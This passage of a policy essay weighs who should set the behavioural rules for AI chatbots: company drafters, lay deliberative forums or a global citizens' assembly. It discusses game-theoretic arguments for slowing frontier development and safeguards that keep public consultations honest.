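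Consultations press members of the public to reconsider their views and often publish the results, but the people who write the rules seldom face the same questioning on the record. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, complains that small groups across the industry decide behind closed doors how AI should behave. Siu helps run the Stanford lab behind the deliberative polls and so has an interest in promoting public deliberation, but recent examples support the complaint. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude. According to the political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, but none from the model's millions of users. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, calls for any structure that governs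 AI to be representative, transparent and accountable.

Company staff do challenge one another. OpenAI lets any employee comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, and dozens have written parts of it. The company reports that real consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely. This process may well test people's views harder than a 45-second turn in an online forum. But outsiders can't see what anyone thought at the start, which objections changed their minds, or whether they were persuaded or deferred to their manager. Because nobody published the drafters' first answers, the drafters look steady, while a critic can point to 28 members of the public who changed sides and call public opinion unstable.

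Companies have reasons for keeping the final decision. OpenAI argues that no one person can keep track of all the behaviours, the training process and the consequences, so people from many departments have to approve changes. The company also considers what is feasible, and usually writes the document to describe behaviour no more than about three months ahead of what its models do. It keeps hard rules that users cannot override against contributing to catastrophes or direct physical harm. Reviewers may also see risks that participants did not consider, as with the tailored political content that OpenAI refused to allow.

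These are good reasons for someone with technical knowledge to check every rule and block any that cannot work or would cause serious harm. They are weaker reasons for letting staff decide how much a lonely user's comfort should count against the risk of dependence. OpenAI writes that its models can't work out which trade-offs to make on ethics and values from intelligence alone, and the same is true of its employees. One of the document's three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", which is reasonable for a company to want but gives the retired teacher no reason to defer to the company's judgement.

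A company could keep its veto and still treat lay people and experts more evenly by presenting each group's reasons to the other and publishing how many people in each group changed their minds. Some objections would involve security details that the company cannot release, but an outside reviewer could check those.

### An assembly independent of laboratories and states

Landemore wants to take some decisions away from the companies. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower development, she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a global citizens' assembly independent of AI laboratories and national governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) starts from the problem that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

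They compare it to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a hare. Suppose a safely paced frontier is worth 10 to each of two laboratories, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If a laboratory believes its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is the better choice when

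10*p* > 6, that is, when *p* > 0.6

Neither laboratory has to be forced, but each needs enough confidence in the other. Landemore and Tang argue that this confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Independent evaluators can do some of the verifying. But if the laboratories bring in the evaluators and also define the risk thresholds, a rival company or government has little reason to trust the verdict. An assembly that represented humanity and answered to no competitor could be a more credible witness.

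The argument fails if the players value winning more than shared safety. If racing is worth 12 when the rival slows down, and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is the better choice at every value of *p*. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, which no witness can solve by reassuring people. Landemore and Tang deny that the situation is a simple prisoner's dilemma. President Trump, whose administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, seems to disagree. Hendrix quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

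Some tasks would also suit an assembly badly. A month before the proposal, Xiyue (2026) argued in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that an assembly should not diagnose technical incidents, partly because the discussion might spread dangerous information. Emergencies are also difficult because they often require a fast response, while democratic legitimacy requires publicly justified limits on power. An assembly could deal with this by deciding beforehand how much risk is tolerable and what officials may do in a crisis, and leaving specialists, who are better placed to judge, to determine whether a system has exceeded that level of risk.

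Independence would be hard to achieve because assembly members would need experts to teach them about the most advanced systems, and many of those experts work for the laboratories. Representation would also be difficult. If an assembly had 1,000 seats distributed by population, Switzerland would get one, and one resident could hardly represent the range of views among the 40 who met there in 2025. Lafont's objection would then apply to billions of people who had never heard the arguments.

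The plan Landemore published in August would start faster and depend more on the companies. The companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and models would draft a global constitution within months. Online groups with AI facilitators would then test and revise the draft, followed by national assemblies, referendums where possible and a final global assembly. The result would resemble the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments face some consequences for ignoring it.

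Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users don't represent humanity and the models might not summarise their views fairly. *The Economist* compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. The reply is that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. That history shows that people can fix a flawed first version, but not that the first version had any right to bind the people it left out. A declaration that nobody can enforce needs less legitimacy, but it would also do less to stop a laboratory from racing its competitors.

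*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay on the website of the Knight Institute at Columbia University, objects to the emphasis on lotteries and deliberation, which it traces partly to Landemore's work. It recommends studying how lasting democratic publics shape collective behaviour and how AI might change them. Unlike an assembly, which disbands after its last meeting, a patients' association or a trade union will still exist to complain if a company breaks its promise two years later, though nobody chose its members to represent the population.

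### Safeguards and their limits

Publishing people's answers from before and after a forum prevents organisers from presenting a majority that formed during the forum as what the public always thought. In the invented example, totals alone would show 16 more supporters but not that 28 people had changed sides. Anonymous individual records would show both, although they wouldn't show why anyone changed.

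Randomising which side each group hears last stops an organiser from giving a favoured side the last word. Suppose 62 per cent support the chatbot rule in groups that heard the case for it last, and 54 per cent in groups that heard the case against it last. The order affects support, but a majority backs the rule either way. If the figures were 56 and 44 per cent, the order would determine whether the rule had majority support, and an overall figure of 50 per cent would hide this. Organisers should therefore report the results for each order separately.

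Independent briefings address a different danger, that whoever pays for a forum decides what its members learn. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans who would choose three constitutions for AI from a pool that includes candidates from leading laboratories. Members would first spend three months on briefings compiled by experts from government and industry. If those experts came from the competing laboratories, the laboratories could influence how members judged their constitutions. To limit that influence, critics of the industry could write half the material. Even a fair course would leave members knowing far more than the people they represent, which is the point Parkinson makes.

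Retesting participants' views some weeks later can reveal that a majority agreed out of fatigue or politeness. But the retest helps only if the company waits for the result before setting the rule, or promises to reopen the rule if the majority disappears.

Asking experts the same questions shows whether only lay people change their views. That comparison needs large samples, but holding the drafters of rules to account does not. If 12 people approve a company's rules, the company can publish how many of them changed their minds after hearing the same objections as the public. Readers would learn a good deal about those 12 people from the count, though little about experts in general.

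### Whether other people accept the result

None of these safeguards gives a say to people who weren't in the forum. Fort Collins, Colorado, gave them a vote in a dispute over 165 acres of public land where a stadium had stood. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, describes how an assembly of 20 residents chosen by lottery spent 30 hours on the question and recommended a mixture of recreation, restored habitat and cultural spaces. Opponents collected enough signatures to put a single-use plan on the ballot, and the city council added the assembly's plan to the same ballot. The assembly's plan won 67 per cent support and the single-use plan won 45 per cent.

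Voters could support both plans, and if the same people voted on each, at least 12 per cent did. Lukensmeyer concludes that voters trusted the deliberative process more. But they may simply have preferred a plan that offered something to walkers, conservationists and families, whoever had written it. This was one local vote, not a survey of attitudes to assemblies, so it is weak evidence for the broader claim that Americans will accept what such bodies decide. The other two cases Lukensmeyer describes, in California and Kentucky, never went to a public vote.

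The vote answered Lafont's objection for that piece of land, because the actual public made the final choice. A company could try something similar by asking a large sample of users to choose between a chatbot rule written by an assembly and one drafted by the company's staff, and telling only a random half who wrote each. If the assembly's rule did much better among users who knew its origin than among those who didn't, people would be giving weight to the process as well as to the rule.
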